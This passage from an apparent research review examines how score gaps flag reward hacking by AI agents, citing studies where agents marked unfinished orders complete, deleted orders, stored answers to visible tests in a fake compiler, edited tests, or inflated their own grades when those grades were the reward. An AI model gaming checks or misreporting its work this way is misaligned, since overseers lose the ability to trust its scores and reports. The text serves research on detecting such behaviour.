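| Fixed rules | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Language model judge | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The rules correctly detected attempts to use the network in all 5 of the honest passes they flagged, but those attempts had nothing to do with cheating.

A pilot with a much smaller model had the opposite problem. In one version, the instructions did not forbid editing tests, and labels based only on the agent's actions marked 9 of 12 runs as false claims of success. In all 9, the agent had edited a contradictory test and said so in its report. When Ghosh forbade editing tests and asked the agent to say if the tests could not all pass, all 12 runs ended with an honest report of failure.

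### Score gaps from honest mistakes

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) provides the best available figures on how often a gap between scores leads to a false alarm. The agents in the study had to check a list of orders against delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders on the list that the agent had marked complete. The agent could raise it by removing unfinished orders or by marking them complete without doing the work. True progress was the share of required orders with a correct entry.

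Three scripted episodes show that the same gap can have different causes.

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Visible score with the manipulation undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed six orders, got three wrong, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Processed three orders, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Processed three orders, removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

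The last column works like the inaction baseline for registers. Only the last two agents gained anything by manipulating the score.

An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B had 35 honest failures in 60 episodes, and the visible score exceeded true progress in 29 of them. A detector that flagged every positive gap would therefore falsely flag 83% of honest failures. Even if it caught all 14 episodes with attempted manipulation, two thirds of its alarms would be false.

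A rule that checked for the two forbidden actions caught all 14 cases of tampering and flagged only 1 of the 35 honest failures, partly because the rule and the labels use the same definitions. It caught none of the 30 cases in which scripted agents raised their scores by adding easy orders that nobody had asked for, an action the rule did not cover.

These rates depend heavily on the agent and the task. In a second study, a smaller model produced 162 honest failures on a modified version of the task. In 160 of them, the visible score was below true progress because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete. A metric that used the absolute difference would have flagged nearly all of the failures, while one that counted only positive gaps would have flagged one.

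Nobody seems to have published such a rate for stronger agents, but there is evidence that they have the same problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. The paper defines the difference in pass rates between the visible and hidden tests as the "reward hacking gap", and counts all of it as hacking.

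When they inspected the programs, however, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In a typical failure, an agent wrote a database whose commands each worked alone but not together. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The clearest exploit was a supposed compiler that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, a gap of 10 points without any exploit.

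The analogy with learning also partly holds for that run. The language model itself didn't change, but an outer search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table instead of the real compiler. Like a learning algorithm, this kind of selection favours manipulation because manipulation raises the score.

*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for coding agents, notes that failures on hidden tests may reflect gaps in the test suite. It also found that some agents cheated but still failed some visible tests, so a comparison limited to perfect scores would miss them.

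Sometimes the scoring program is at fault, not the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes checking each suspected case against what the agent did, what it submitted and what the grader credited. If a grader gives credit for an empty submission, the score is unsupported even though the agent did not exploit anything. Conversely, an agent may copy leaked answers but get no credit for them, so the cheating does not raise its score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) grades the work again before deciding whether an agent's claim of success was false. An agent that reports success but scores zero may be right if the original grader made a mistake.

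### Models that learn from their own grades

Only experiments that train the model can show whether learning from a corruptible score produces more corruption. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment classification, simple arithmetic and summarisation. In one condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came only from an external score. The difference between the grade and the external score corresponds to the feedback-register discrepancy.

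On summarisation, this difference averaged about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so roughly 60% of the discrepancy was present without any incentive. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence. Another possible cause is that the two numbers are on different scales. The external score measured word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary may score low because it uses different words. On arithmetic and sentiment, where answers are either right or wrong, the difference was near zero or negative when the grade was ignored.

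The ignored grade is a good baseline because the model performs the same two steps in both conditions. For a given answer, the reward doesn't depend on the grade, so, as in decoupled approval, the average update doesn't directly favour higher or lower grades. (Grades can still shift indirectly, since the model uses the same weights to answer and to grade.)

The remaining 0.37 is the effect of making the grade the reward, but higher grades may not account for all of it, because worse summaries also widen the gap. Llama's external score on summarisation was about 0.05 when it rewarded itself, compared with 0.20 for a version trained on the external score without self-grading. Mistral inflated its grades while still getting 75% of arithmetic problems right, so good task performance did not rule out an inflated reward.

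### Good results by mistake

A favourable comparison of scores can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the rules. Each model was shown the observed reward but not the hidden reward, which measured what the designers wanted. The hidden reward is therefore closer to Everitt and colleagues' true reward than to a written value, and the gap between observed and hidden reward can include gaming as well as tampering.

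One gridworld tests whether an agent allows itself to be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden reward of 41.27, about the maximum, and an observed reward of −1.64, so it appeared to accept interruption at the expense of its own reward. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the square, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked up the item.

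In another gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had 5.01 for both, so its discrepancy was zero. Its hidden reward was the highest of the four models, but only about a third of the maximum. A zero discrepancy could mean that the model avoided the trick or that it never found it.

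Judging models by the size of the gap can even single out the wrong one. In a boat race, the agent should complete laps but can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

| Model | Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Stepped back and forth | 9.43 | 12.66 | −3.23 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Completed laps | 24.07 | 48.42 | −24.35 |

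The model that did the task has the larger absolute difference. A threshold of 10 would flag it and clear the one that exploited the arrow.

Missing instructions explain only part of the poor results. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction.
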